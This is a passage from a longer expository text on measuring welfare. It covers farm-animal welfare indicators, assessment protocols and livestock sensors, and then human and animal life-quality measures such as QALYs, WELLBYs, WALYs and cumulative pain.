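4. Use the indicators that pass to test others, for example whether a new way of handling goats upsets them.

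The third step matters most. A chain of reasoning fails if any inference in it fails, so a chain of ten inferences that are each 95% reliable is correct only about 60% of the time. Separate tests instead support each other. If the food assumption and the company assumption each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%.

However, errors are often related. Being alone and seeing food out of reach are both upsetting and arousing, so a sign that tracks only arousal could pass both tests. A good experiment also needs something arousing but pleasant, such as food that is about to arrive, to separate how strong a feeling is from whether it is good or bad.

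All these tests also assume that the animal has conscious feelings. If a goat's ears, calls and heart rate all respond to food and company, some internal process probably connects these responses, but a sceptic can say the process is unconscious. *Should animal welfare be defined in terms of consciousness* (2022) discusses how defining welfare by consciousness makes its indicators hard to validate, and favours keeping consciousness in the definition. That seems right, because leaving it out would make the measurements easier to validate, but they would no longer be about the conscious feelings that make cruelty wrong.

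### What a welfare assessor does

Assessors usually have only a few hours on a farm, which is too little time to train hens with lights. Three common methods differ mainly in how they turn observations into a judgment.

The Five Domains model covers nutrition, physical environment, health, behavioural interactions and mental state. An assessor grades each of the first four from A (no compromise) to E (severe compromise), then judges their combined effect on mental state. An empty trough, for example, is a problem of nutrition, but it matters because the animal feels hungry. The model's designers rejected numerical scores because they didn't want people to average grades without thinking. But the step from A to B may be smaller than the step from C to D, so the model can't rank a farm with one D and three Bs against one with four Cs.

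In the Welfare Quality protocol, assessors visit a farm, examine a sample of animals and record measures such as body condition and lameness. A formula combines these into scores for twelve criteria, then for four principles: good feeding, good housing, good health and appropriate behaviour. A farm rates "excellent" if it scores above 55 out of 100 on all four principles and above 80 on two of them. "Enhanced" requires above 20 on all four and above 55 on two, and "acceptable" requires above 10 on all four and above 20 on three.

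These thresholds limit how far good scores can make up for bad ones. A farm with scores of 85, 82, 60 and 58 is excellent, while a farm with 95, 95, 95 and 15 is only acceptable, although its average is higher. This is a sensible way to avoid giving high ratings to farms that keep healthy animals in barren pens. But Browning points out that the weights come largely from expert opinion and that the criteria partly reflect what citizens and consumers care about, neither of which is evidence of what matters most to the animals.

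Some models add up weighted scores. In SOWEL, a model for breeding sows, enough eating places score 1, limited places ½ and restricted places 0. Nobody has shown that going from limited to restricted places is as bad for a sow as going from enough to limited. Browning still prefers models of this kind because anyone can see the weights and correct them. The weight of a condition such as shelter could be based on animals' reactions, by measuring their mood before and after changing only that condition.

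In Qualitative Behaviour Assessment, an observer watches how animals move and hold themselves as well as what they do. For each term on a list, such as "nervous" or "curious", the observer marks a point on a line from minimum to maximum. Researchers convert the marks to numbers and look for overall patterns, such as a range from tense to relaxed. The method is quick and can capture good moods as well as bad ones. Welfare Quality uses this method to score positive emotional state.

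Browning reports that observers agree well with each other after little training. However, *The future of farm animal welfare science* (Widowski and Chou, 2026) describes a review of 193 papers that used fixed lists of terms. The review found wide differences in how researchers chose the terms, trained observers and analysed the results.

Observers can also agree because they share a bias. In a 2014 experiment, Frank Tuyttens and colleagues showed students the same footage of hens with different labels, and the students rated the hens' mood more favourably when they thought the farm was organic. A similar bias may have affected a study that Widowski and Chou summarise. Farms that kept calves with cows got better Welfare Quality scores than farms that separated them early, and the gap was larger for emotional state and behaviour than for physical health. Keeping the animals together may well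 make them happier, but assessors can see that they are together and may expect them to be happy.

### From a camera to a trimmed hoof

An assessor sees a farm for one day, while sensors can collect data all year. Gait scoring in dairy cows is a good example because lameness is painful but easy to miss. Hudson, Nicodemus and colleagues (2026), in *Hooves, Sensors, and Signals*, put its usual prevalence at about 20% to 30% of a herd. A system made by CattleEye, a company in Belfast, works in four steps:

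1. A camera above the passage out of the milking parlour films each cow for about two seconds.
2. Software tracks points on her body, and a neural network turns their movement into a score from 0 to 100. Each band of 25 points corresponds to one grade on a scale that vets use.
3. The farmer gets a report the next day. Farmers Weekly's *How a low-cost camera improves lameness detection for dairy farm* explains that each farm can set its own score for putting a cow on the hoof-trimming list.
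4. Someone lifts the cow's foot, finds the cause and treats it.

The first three steps help only if they find lame cows that people would have missed, or find them sooner.

*Video-Based Automated Lameness Detection for Dairy Cows* describes a test on 903 cows in three herds. For more than 80% of cows, the system and two vets agreed on whether the cow was in the two lamer grades. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because if a quarter of the cows are lame, a system that classes every cow as not lame will agree with the vets 75% of the time.

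*Evaluation of a fully automated 2-dimensional imaging system*, by Siachos, Griffiths and colleagues, describes a larger and more convincing test, which compared the system with four trained vets on 11 British farms. Hung (2026), in *Animal Welfare and Policy Risk Index (AWPRI)*, reports that the system was close to experienced assessors in accuracy across 40,116 pairs of scores.

Matching human observers is a fairly low standard, however, because they agree only moderately with each other. Hudson and colleagues cite a study that measured observers' agreement on cows' gait using kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The average was 0.48 before training and 0.52 afterwards. The camera's main advantage is therefore probably that it can score the whole herd every day. But if vets disagree about what a lame cow looks like, software that copies their judgments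 will be inconsistent too.

There is much less evidence that cows end up less lame. FarmingUK's *Autonomous detection system reduces lameness four-fold, study says* reports a trial on one large British dairy farm, where automatically monitored cows had up to four times fewer cases of lameness than cows monitored by people. But "up to" describes the best result, and one farm can't show what happens on farms with fewer staff to treat the cows. AABP's *Grad Student Competition* describes a newer American study that compared two commercial cameras with human scores between April 2025 and January 2026. It tests whether the cameras are accurate, but not whether they reduce lameness.

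Farmers may not act on alerts. Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa (2022), in *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare*, cite a study of tags that raised an alert when a cow's activity, eating or lying time fell by more than 30%. Farmers went to look at the cow after only 21% of alerts. They responded more often on weekdays and when there were fewer than 20 alerts a day. If a system detects 80% of sick cows and the farmer responds to 21% of alerts, whether correct or false, then alerts lead to visits for only about one sick cow in six. Some of the ignored alerts may have been for cows the farmer already knew about.

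### Listening for coughs

Sound monitors in pig barns have a different limitation. *Monitoring of Respiratory Disease Patterns in a Multimicrobially Infected Pig Population* used SoundTalks, a commercial device that separates coughs from other noise. It compares coughing levels with the previous day's and gives a health score from 0 to 100. The device shows green for a score of 60 or more, yellow for 40 to 59, and red for anything lower. Two devices covered a batch of about 520 pigs.

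A red light shows that pigs are coughing, but not which ones, so someone still has to find them. If the score depends mainly on the change since yesterday, a barn where pigs cough steadily for weeks might look normal.

Recent studies suggest that such sounds can give early warning. *Exploratory Room-Level Acoustic Soundscape Monitoring of Cough-like Events*, from July 2026, compared two rooms holding 52 pigs in all, one with restricted ventilation. A model that used only sound gave a median of 34 minutes' warning before the air exceeded quality limits, enough time to check a fan. But with only one room of each kind, any other difference between the rooms could have affected the sounds. *Pilot Room-Level Acoustic and Physiological Monitoring of Respiratory Disturbance in Pigs* found more coughing in a room of infected pigs than in a room of healthy ones, but had the same weakness. Neither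 experiment tested whether pigs on a working farm are better off with the microphones.

### What commercial sensors cover

Most farm sensors on sale have not passed an independent test. *A Systematic Review on Validated Precision Livestock Farming Technologies for Pig Production* (Gómez, Stygar and colleagues, 2021) found 83 commercial products in 2020 that could help to assess pigs' welfare. Only 5% had external validation, meaning a test on different animals from those used to build the system. For dairy cattle, Tuyttens and colleagues put the figure at 14%. Both figures are several years old, and the gait-scoring trials show that some products have since had serious tests.

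External tests matter because a classifier can learn the wrong thing. Tuyttens and colleagues cite software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of nearly all the wolf pictures. A lameness camera could similarly rely on features of one farm's floor or lighting.

Garrido, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Reliably Detect Respiratory Diseases through Precision Farming?*, found that few systems for detecting respiratory disease combined good performance, a test under field conditions and a reliable standard for comparison.

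Commercial products also cover a narrow part of welfare. Gómez and colleagues found that 45% of the pig products were scales, feeders, drinkers and similar devices, and 26% were ordinary cameras, mostly for estimating weight. They found a lack of technology for assessing affective states, good or bad. Schillings, Bennett and Rose (2021), in *Exploring the Potential of Precision Livestock Farming Technologies*, sorted 247 papers and various commercial products by the Five Domains. Farmers could already buy systems for feeding, temperature, weight, lameness and activity. Systems for detecting pain or stress, and one for detecting play in calves, were at the proof-of-concept stage.

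In *A Systematic Review of Precision Livestock Farming in the Poultry Sector*, Rowe, Dawkins and Gebhardt-Henrich (2019) found that research on poultry focused more on health and welfare than on production. The focus seems to narrow to production when companies decide what to sell and farmers decide what to buy. Tuyttens and colleagues cite a survey of Italian dairy farms in which 48.6% had automatic detection of oestrus, which shows when to inseminate a cow, and 0.2% had automatic monitoring of locomotion, which can detect lameness. Missed inseminations and lameness both cost farmers money, but the cost of lameness is easier to overlook.

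The gaps persist in newer research. *Integrating physiological indicators and Precision Livestock Farming* (Pastorelli, Iacono and colleagues, 2026) compared 144 studies with the European Commission's 13 indicators of animal welfare. Body surface temperature, heart rate and breathing rate were the most common physiological measures. None of the studies used sensors to examine the relationship between people and animals, although fear of a stockperson can make an animal's daily life worse.

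### Calls and faces

Software that infers emotion from calls or faces could fill part of this gap. In 2022 Briefer and colleagues published a study of 7,414 calls from 411 pigs, recorded in situations from suckling to castration. A neural network classified the calls as positive or negative with about 92% accuracy. Other researchers have built early systems to detect signs of pain in sheep's faces.

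The 92% figure measures agreement with the researchers' labels, which were based mainly on the situation each pig was in. The network therefore learned which calls pigs make when people think they should be happy or distressed. This is a reasonable start, since few people would dispute that castration distresses pigs, but it covers only the first two steps of Browning's method. An independent check would be to give pigs a painkiller, or test them for judgement bias, and see whether the calls change as expected.

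Microphones also can't detect pigs that suffer quietly, such as a sick pig lying still. In the ventilation experiment, the room with worse air had more aggressive calls and more normal calls, so the amount of calling is not a simple measure of how pigs feel.

### The dispute over precision livestock farming

Schillings and colleagues see a real chance for sensors to reduce suffering. Sensors can reveal a broken drinker before the animals become very thirsty, or a cough before it becomes pneumonia. Cameras can weigh pigs without the handling that frightens many of them. But all these gains depend on farmers acting on the data, and most of the gains move animals from a bad state towards a neutral one. Schillings and colleagues see less potential so far for the technology to promote play, exploration and other pleasures.

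Tuyttens and colleagues think enthusiasm has outrun the evidence. Their twelve threats fall into four groups:

- Equipment can break down, hurt the animals, give wrong readings, or draw attention to what is easy to measure. One tag for tracking chickens injured them. A new design solved that problem, but then red mites colonised it.
- Farmers can trust the system too much or too little, spend less time with the animals, and lose the skill of noticing problems themselves.
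- Farms can change to suit the technology, for instance by keeping pens bare so that cameras see the animals clearly, or by becoming larger and more intensive.
- Society can come to care less about animals, give some species far more attention than others, and eat more meat as it gets cheaper.

These threats are not equally likely. Breakdowns happen, but back-up power and alarms can limit the damage. Tuyttens and colleagues admit that the effects on society are speculative. The link with intensive farming has some support, since farms with more automation tend to have larger herds and more cows per worker. But large farms can afford more equipment, so it is unclear how much the technology itself encourages growth.

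One worry is that monitoring helps animals survive harsher conditions, and so makes those conditions profitable. This could happen under the European rule that lets farmers crowd broilers more closely if few of them die. Suppose new sensors detect disease and ventilation faults early, and a farm's mortality by 42 days falls from 4% to 3%. After enough low-mortality flocks, the farmer may be allowed to move up to the highest density. Fewer birds would then die, but all of them would have less room. Without that rule, the same sensors would probably make the birds better off, so it makes more sense to change the rule than to reject the sensors.

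In *The shape of welfare*, Werkheiser argues that some of the dispute is about what welfare means. One idea of welfare concerns an animal's body, another its mind, and another its ability to live according to its nature. A hen that goes outdoors can hunt insects, which suits her nature. Her mind may benefit from the variety but suffer from the fear of hawks, and her body is safer inside. A shed that automatically adjusts temperature, light and feed may reduce her stress while making her life less natural, so two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether her welfare has improved.

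Werkheiser proposes showing several ideas of welfare at once instead of choosing one. Each carton of eggs could carry a chart made from sensor data, with a separate axis for each kind of welfare and a line joining the scores. Shoppers could look for the shape that matches their values. Animal advocates might object that such a label makes people comfortable about killing animals, but Werkheiser replies that how to treat farmed animals is a separate question from whether to farm them, and that their treatment matters to them either way.

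Showing several scores is better than hiding disagreements inside one, but the chart could mislead people. Current sensors would provide plenty of data for the body axis and very little for the mind axis, so shoppers might take a chart based mostly on physical data as evidence of a good life. Werkheiser hopes people will work to increase the size of the shape, but its size depends on the order of the axes as well as the scores. With four axes, scores of 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2 in that order enclose an area of 0.72, while the same scores in the order 1, 0.2, 1, 0.2 enclose 0.40. A bar chart would avoid this problem.

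The dispute is about facts as well as concepts. Even someone who cares only about animals' feelings needs to know whether farmers check the cows after an alert, and whether they use the hours they save to be with their animals or to keep more of them.

### Averages and the worst-off animals

Sensors usually track cows individually, because one cow is valuable enough to justify a tag. A single chicken or fish is not, so sensors for these species mostly describe a group. Tuyttens and colleagues worry that this will widen the gap in how much attention different species get. Measuring groups also makes it easier to overlook the animals that suffer most.

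Suppose a shed holds 20,000 broilers. 3% are severely lame and have a quality of life of −0.6, while the other 97% have a quality of life of 0.30. The average is 0.27. If the number of severely lame birds doubles, another 600 birds are in constant pain, yet the average falls only to 0.25. If life for the others also improves slightly, from 0.30 to 0.33, the average doesn't fall.

Some sensors miss the animals that are worst off. A platform scale weighs only the birds that step onto it, and a bird that can hardly walk may never do so. A camera at the exit of a milking parlour does not film a cow too lame to leave the hospital pen.

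A better report would give the share of animals below some threshold, or the average for the worst 5%. How long each animal suffers also matters. If 3% of a flock of 20,000 is lame every day, the same 600 birds may be lame for weeks, or many birds may each be lame for a short time. Most people would consider the first case more unfair, even if the total suffering is equal. Neither a daily flock figure nor a single visit by an assessor can distinguish the two cases. Tracking each bird would, but the tags may hurt the birds, as the chicken trackers did.

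Finding the worst-off animals also requires more accuracy than estimating an average. Suppose a camera correctly classifies 90% of lame birds and 90% of sound ones. If 3% of the flock is lame, the camera flags 12.4% of the birds, and only about a fifth of those are lame. A farmer who knows the error rates can correct the total, but still has to go into the shed to see which birds need help.

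## Measures that combine length and quality of life

An early death may deprive a cow or a patient of good years or spare them bad ones, so judging it requires an estimate of how good their remaining time would have been. Health economists and vets have built measures for this that multiply each stretch of life by a score for its quality, much as the lifetime-welfare formula does. For people, the score usually comes from a questionnaire.

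### Questionnaires for patients and older people

EQ-5D, one of the most widely used quality-of-life questionnaires, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version, each has five levels, which makes 3,125 possible health states. A scoring table gives each state a value, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Some states score below 0. In an Australian table for the older three-level version, the worst state scores −0.217, according to *Quality of life in older adults following a hip fracture*.

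ICECAP-O covers what older people are able to do and be, in line with Sen's approach. *Capability versus health* lists its five items:

- attachment (having friends and people to love)
- security (being able to look ahead without worrying)
- role (having something to do that others appreciate)
- enjoyment
- control (being independent).

Each item has four levels, and the total runs from 0 to 1. Zero here means having none of these capabilities, which is different from being dead.

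ASCOT, a questionnaire for social care, has eight items, including food, safety, company, dignity and control over daily life. *A systematic review of instruments for measuring outcomes in economic evaluation* points out that neither ICECAP-O nor ASCOT has a health item as such.

The choice of questionnaire affects the score of a resident of home B who spends the day in a chair. On EQ-5D she loses points if she has trouble walking, but not for having no say in where she goes. On ICECAP-O and ASCOT she loses points for lack of control, but a painful hip lowers her score only if it affects something else they measure. In *Exploration of the content validity and feasibility of the EQ-5D-3L, ICECAP-O*, ten older adults tried all three questionnaires and thought none fully captured their quality of life.

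### When someone else answers

People with mild or moderate dementia can often rate their own quality of life, but many people with severe dementia cannot. DEMQOL, a questionnaire for people with dementia, therefore has a second version for a carer to answer. With QUALIDEM, a Dutch scale for care homes, staff record how often they have seen a resident look, for example, cheerful, restless or withdrawn.

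Such proxies usually give lower ratings than the people themselves. Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, pooled 96 studies in which people with dementia and their proxies both rated the person's quality of life. On the three-level EQ-5D, people with dementia gave themselves 0.72 on average, while proxies giving their own opinion gave them 0.55. On ICECAP-O, the averages were 0.67 and 0.56. The EQ-5D gap of 0.17 is almost as large as the difference in quality between the invented homes A and B, so a home could seem to improve greatly just because residents filled in the form instead of proxies.

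The gap is smaller if proxies answer as they think the person would. In one study, people with dementia rated their own quality of life at 34.7 on a scale for Alzheimer's disease. Their carers rated it at 32.1 when answering as they thought the person would, and at 29.5 when giving their own view.

DEMQOL's apparent exception, in which carers' average score was about two points higher than that of the people with dementia, seems to come from the scoring. The carers' version has 31 questions and the other has 28, so its maximum is 124 instead of 112. As a share of each scale's range, the average was 76% for the people with dementia and 68% for the carers. This scoring difference may also explain part of the advantage that Engel and colleagues found, across all questionnaires, for proxies who answer as the person would.

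It isn't obvious whether people with dementia or their carers give the better rating. *Proxy reporting of health-related quality of life for people with dementia* notes that people with dementia tend to compare themselves with their peers, while carers compare them with how they used to be. A daughter may therefore give her mother a low rating because she misses how her mother was, even if her mother is enjoying her day. But a proxy can also miss suffering. *Convergent validity of EQ-5D with core outcomes in dementia* found especially poor agreement on pain and anxiety, which are hard for others to see.

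### Quality-adjusted life years

The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is the standard combined measure in health economics. If a person spends tᵢ years in health state i, and that state has value uᵢ, then

QALYs = Σ uᵢ × tᵢ

Ten years at 0.6 come to 6 QALYs, the same as six years in full health.

The values often come from a time trade-off. An interviewer asks people to imagine living ten years in some state of health, followed by death, and to say how many years in full health would be just as good. If the answer is x years, the state's value is x/10. Someone who answers six years, and so would give up four years of life for full health, values the state at 0.6.

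States worse than death need a different question, because people who consider a state worse than death would not accept even one day in it. One solution is to add ten healthy years before the time in that state. If ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state are only as good as eight healthy years, the state's value is (8 − 10)/10, or −0.2.

These values depend a good deal on the situation people imagine. In *Does context matter?*, people in Australia, Ireland and the UK compared EQ-5D states with and without a palliative setting. Based on UK answers, 12.2% of states were worse than being dead when no setting was described, compared with 24.6% when the person had three months to live and limited support. The proportional increases in the other two countries were similar or larger. An ordinary scoring table may therefore give inaccurate values for patients near death, for whom the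 position of zero, the value of being dead, matters most.

QALYs also give little weight to care for the dying, because these patients have little time left to benefit. Raising a patient's quality of life from 0.2 to 0.6 for the last month of life gains 0.033 QALYs. Keeping someone else alive for an extra 15 days at a quality of 0.8 gains as much.

### Wellbeing-adjusted life years and the neutral point

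EQ-5D leaves out much of what makes life good, so some economists prefer to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. *Local Landscapes, Evolving Minds* gives a proposed UK value of £13,000 per WELLBY. *Where's WALY?* (Johnson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2016) explored a similar measure based on a mental wellbeing questionnaire, because EQ-5D may not suit public health and mental health programmes.

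If everyone lives equally long, WELLBYs can be compared without deciding where the neutral point is. If a programme also saves lives, the sum has to start from that point, n:

WELLBYs = Σ (sᵢ − n) × tᵢ

where sᵢ is satisfaction during period i. *Quality adjusted life years based on health and consumption* gives an example in which 2 out of 10 represents a life barely worth living. An extra year for someone at 5 is then worth 3 WELLBYs, or £39,000 at the proposed price. With n at 0 it is worth £65,000, and with n at 5 it is worth nothing.

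No survey has settled where n lies, and people disagree about the equivalent point for health. In *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, 23% of people judging for an adult considered the worst state on a version of EQ-5D better than being dead, and most of the others considered it worse. Over half could name a state so bad that they would choose immediate death instead. Setting zero by asking about death also captures more than how life feels, since people may prefer death because they fear being a burden.

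### Days alive and at home

A simpler measure needs no questionnaire. It counts the days in a fixed period that a patient spends alive and out of hospital or a nursing home:

days at home = length of the period − days in institutions − days after death

Counting days at home has a practical advantage in trials with many deaths. *Prioritizing attributes of approaches to analyzing patient-centered outcomes* points out that researchers cannot measure the time to discharge for a patient who dies in hospital. They can still count that patient's days at home, even if the total is zero.

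Researchers have to decide how to score someone who goes home and then dies. In a version for surgical patients that Paul Myles and colleagues tested in 2017, anyone who dies within 30 days scores zero. A patient who had 15 good days at home before dying on day 20 therefore scores the same as one who died on the operating table. Under the formula above, the first patient scores 15.

Most people want to be at home, but the measure counts a day there in full even if the person is alone and in pain. It also gives a score of zero to someone happily settled in a care home, unless the researchers count the care home as home.

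### One patient, two plans

Suppose a man of 84 can go home after a stroke or move to a nursing home. At home he would live two years, with a life satisfaction of 6. In the nursing home he would live three years, with a life satisfaction of 4.5, because he would miss his neighbours and his own kitchen. His EQ-5D value would be 0.5 in both places, because the EQ-5D doesn't measure either loss. He would spend no time in hospital either way.

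| Measure | Own home | Nursing home | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years lived | 2 | 3 | Nursing home |
| QALYs | 1.0 | 1.5 | Nursing home |
| WELLBYs, neutral point at 2 | 8.0 | 7.5 | Own home |
| WELLBYs, neutral point at 0 | 12.0 | 13.5 | Nursing home |
| Days alive and at home | 730 | 0 | Own home |

QALYs favour the nursing home. WELLBYs favour the man's own home if the neutral point is 2, but they favour the nursing home if it is below 1.5. The decision therefore depends on a number that nobody knows to within half a point, and asking him which he would prefer is a better guide.

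### Welfare-adjusted life years for animals

Teng, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2018), in *Welfare-Adjusted Life Years (WALY)*, adapted this approach to dogs. Their measure counts losses, so a higher figure is worse. It adds the years a disease takes away to the years a dog lives with poor welfare, weighted by how poor it is:

WALYs = Σ (Pᵢ × Dᵢ × wᵢ) + L

Pᵢ is the chance that a dog with the disease develops problem i, Dᵢ is how long the problem lasts, and wᵢ is its severity, from 0 for the best welfare imaginable to 1 for the worst. L is the number of years lost to early death.

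The weights came from 61 vets, who compared pairs of imaginary sick dogs and also did a time trade-off on a dog's behalf. Atopic dermatitis, an itchy skin disease, had the highest total of the ten diseases studied, at 9.7 WALYs, although it took no years off dogs' lives and would have ranked last in a count of deaths. Dilated cardiomyopathy, a heart disease, totalled 7.4 WALYs, nearly all from early death.

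But the formula treats a year of being dead as a loss of 1, as bad as a year of the worst welfare imaginable, so putting a suffering dog down can never reduce the total loss. When the vets compared death with the other problems, their answers gave it a weight of about 0.56. When Teng and colleagues recalculated the totals with that weight, the heart disease fell to 4.3 WALYs and the skin disease stayed at 9.7.

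The individual weights are hard to trust. Based on the vets' answers, 22 problems scored worse than death, including blindness, which many dogs cope with well. Being overweight scored worse than obesity, and mild spinal pain scored worse than severe spinal pain. Teng and colleagues attribute these results to the limited set of pairs they asked vets to compare.

Some measures for farm animals leave early death out on purpose. *Framework for integrating animal welfare into life cycle sustainability assessment* multiplies each animal's lifespan by one minus its quality of life, and counts the time spent in slaughter as a total loss. One reason it gives is that death may be a release for an animal whose life is full of suffering. But since quality never exceeds 1, every extra day adds to the total unless it is perfect. A pig with 200 days at 0.9 has a loss of 20 days, and a pig with 100 days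 at 0.85 has a loss of only 15, even though its life was shorter and worse. (The same framework has a second indicator for lives lost.)

### Adding up time in pain

The Welfare Footprint method measures how long animals spend in pain of different intensities. "Pain" here includes other unpleasant feelings, such as fear and hunger. Alonso and Schuck-Paim (2021), in *Pain-Track*, define four levels by how much they disrupt behaviour:

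- Annoying pain is easy to ignore most of the time.
- Hurtful pain gets in the way of daily activities and pleasures, but doesn't stop them.
- Disabling pain prevents most activity and enjoyment, and often sleep.
- Excruciating pain is so bad that many people would rather die than bear it.

The researcher splits an injury or illness into stages, then estimates how long each lasts and how likely each level of pain is during it. The average time in pain at level k is

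Cₖ = v × Σ (dⱼ × pⱼₖ)

where dⱼ is the length of stage j, pⱼₖ is the share of that stage spent at level k, and v is the share of the population affected. For the first hour after a broken leg, Alonso and Schuck-Paim assume a 10% chance of excruciating pain, 70% of disabling pain and 20% of hurtful pain. That gives 6, 42 and 12 minutes.

The method includes duration, which the heat stress threshold for sheep leaves out. *The Welfare Impact of Heat Stress in South American Beef Cattle* applies it by splitting each day's heat stress into segments according to how intense the discomfort probably is.

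Alonso and Schuck-Paim keep the four totals separate because nobody knows how many hours of annoying pain are as bad as a minute of excruciating pain. As a result, two farms sometimes can't be ranked. Suppose hens on one farm spend 100 hours in hurtful pain, and hens on another spend 20 hours in hurtful pain and 5 hours in disabling pain. The second farm is better only if an hour of disabling pain is less than 16 times as bad as an hour of hurtful pain.

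The estimates also depend on who makes them. Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework* describes a test in which three animal welfare scientists redid four estimates for chickens, using the same references as the original team. Their ranges mostly overlapped by less than half, which suggests each scientist was too confident. The scientists agreed more on sudden, severe harms, such as electrocution, than on long-lasting ones, such as heat stress.

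The method can be used to check whether slower-growing chickens suffer more in total because they live longer, a concern that Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment* discusses. SEI, an environmental research institute, reports that a later study found at least 33 fewer hours of intense pain in slower-growing birds than in fast-growing ones, or about 3% of a 42-day life. The result is plausible, given how lame fast-growing birds can be. However, in the Rethink Priorities test, the original team had estimated much less heat stress and milder pain for slower-growing birds than the other scientists did. If its estimates for fast-growing birds were not equally low, the estimated advantage of the slower breed is too large.

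Cumulative pain leaves out pleasure and lost life. A chick that dies painlessly on its first day has an almost perfect score.

### States worse than death

Combined measures allow values below zero for states worse than death, and many seriously ill people think such states exist. Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern surveyed 180 patients in a Philadelphia hospital for *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016). The patients were all 60 or older and had illnesses such as advanced cancer or heart failure. They rated ten conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death".

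Albert (2016) reports in *Worse than death?...Dependence* that more than 60% of patients rated incontinence, being unable to get out of bed, and depending on a breathing machine as equal to or worse than death. Fewer than 15% said this of using a wheelchair, being stuck at home, or being in moderate pain all the time. According to Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?*, over half also said this of constant confusion, tube feeding, and needing care all the time. A reward function that counts only pain, like the one behind the pain-only sedation policy, would leave out most of what these patients dread.

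In a later study of 29 older people with serious illnesses (SAGE Palliative Medicine, 2022), the features that most often made a state worse than death were being a burden on loved ones and being unable to keep up human connections, neither of which EQ-5D covers.

Many care-home residents spend a long time in such states, and a survival-based metric counts all of that time as success. Hakimjavadi, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive and Functional Decline Among Long-Term Care Residents*, followed 120,238 people admitted to care homes in Ontario. Among those who permanently lost the ability to make everyday decisions, 42% lived for more than a year afterwards, as did 48% of those who became permanently incontinent and 21% of those who became totally dependent on others.

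This doesn't mean that these residents would be better off dead. In CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, one of the researchers behind the hospital survey notes that most of the patients were not living in the states they rated, and that people often adapt to things they once thought unbearable. The researcher adds that the patients may have focused on the one problem named and forgotten everything else that would still be good. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients* adds that someone who calls a state worse than death would not necessarily want treatment to stop.

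Preferences about length and quality of life also vary with the situation. *Social and clinical determinants of preferences and their achievement* asked 138 older people in palliative care to imagine being seriously ill with limited time to live. Of these, 54% put quality of life first, 3% put length first, and 39% considered them equally important. But in *International Survey to Establish Prioritized Outcomes for Trials*, patients and families ranked death as the most important outcome for COVID-19 trials. Many people with COVID-19 could expect years of normal life if they recovered, so survival was worth more to them.

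### How disabled people rate their own lives

Outsiders tend to underrate life with a disability. In 1994 Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues asked emergency staff whether they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury. 18% thought they would, while 92% of people who had such injuries were glad to be alive. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported that 54% of their interviewees with serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent.

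Even people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can move little except their eyes, often report being happy. When Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed members of a French patients' association in 2011, 65 rated their wellbeing, of whom 47 said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy. Only about half of those invited responded, and the least happy may have been the least likely to take part. Still, few healthy people would have expected even half of the respondents to be happy.

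Some of the difference may be adaptive preference, and some may come from how people use the scale, since "good" can mean "good for someone in my position". Much of it probably arises because outsiders picture the terrible first month rather than the tenth year, when the person has friends, work and a way of getting about.

QALY values mostly come from the general public, so they may contain this error. An alternative is to use ratings from people living in each health state. *Integrating health promotion with and for older people*, a Swedish trial protocol, describes a plan to calculate QALYs from such ratings and then check the results against values from the British public.

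### The charge that QALYs discriminate

Suppose a treatment would give ten more years either to a wheelchair user, whose EQ-5D value is 0.6, or to someone in full health. Treating the wheelchair user gains 6 QALYs and treating the other person gains 10, so a health service that maximises QALYs will save the person in full health. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because a person who has already had the bad luck to become disabled then gets lower priority for life-saving treatment. In 2019 the National Council on Disability, which advises the US government, urged federal agencies not to rely on QALYs. Older people have a similar complaint, since they have fewer years left to gain.

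Defenders reply that QALYs can also favour disabled people. Someone whose quality of life is rated 0.6 can gain up to 0.4 QALYs a year from better care, while someone rated 0.95 can gain at most 0.05. This applies to treatments that improve quality of life, but it doesn't help a disabled person whose life is in danger.

Using disabled people's own ratings would reduce the problem. If the wheelchair user's value rose from 0.6 to 0.85, saving her life would gain 8.5 QALYs. But restoring her ability to walk for those ten years would then gain 1.5 QALYs instead of 4, so treatments for disability would look less worthwhile.

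The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which assesses the value of new drugs in the US, also reports the "equal value of life years gained". This measure gives each added year the same value whatever the patient's health, and counts improvements in quality of life only during years the patient would have lived anyway. The wheelchair user and the healthy person therefore gain equally from ten more years.

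The drawback is that the equal-value measure leaves out the quality of the added years. If one drug gives a patient five more years at a quality weight of 0.3 and another gives the same patient five more years at 0.8, the QALY gains are 1.5 and 4. The two drugs score the same on this measure because, like a survival-based metric, it counts only the length of the added time.

The charge of discrimination applies to choices between people. If a resident's carers compare two plans for her, a low score counts against the plan that received it, and nobody else benefits. Software that advises on one patient's treatment could therefore use quality weights, preferably her own, without ranking her below anyone, but software that uses them to decide which of 40 patients a nurse visits first would be ranking the patients against each other.

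### Averages that rise when people die

Only living people have a quality-of-life score. Statisticians call this problem truncation by death. It differs from ordinary missing data because a patient who skips a questionnaire still has a quality of life, while a dead patient has none. If the patients with the worst quality of life die, the average among survivors rises.

Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*, explain four remedies:

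- The composite approach gives the dead a score, such as zero, and includes them in the average.
- The while-alive approach uses each person's scores up to death, for example the last one.
- The hypothetical approach estimates what the scores would have been if nobody had died.
- The principal stratum approach compares only people who would have survived under either treatment.

The earlier example of a home with 80 residents at 0.7 and 20 at 0.2 shows how they differ. Suppose two homes start like this. Nobody dies in the careful home, while in the neglectful home the 20 unhappy residents die and the others are unaffected.

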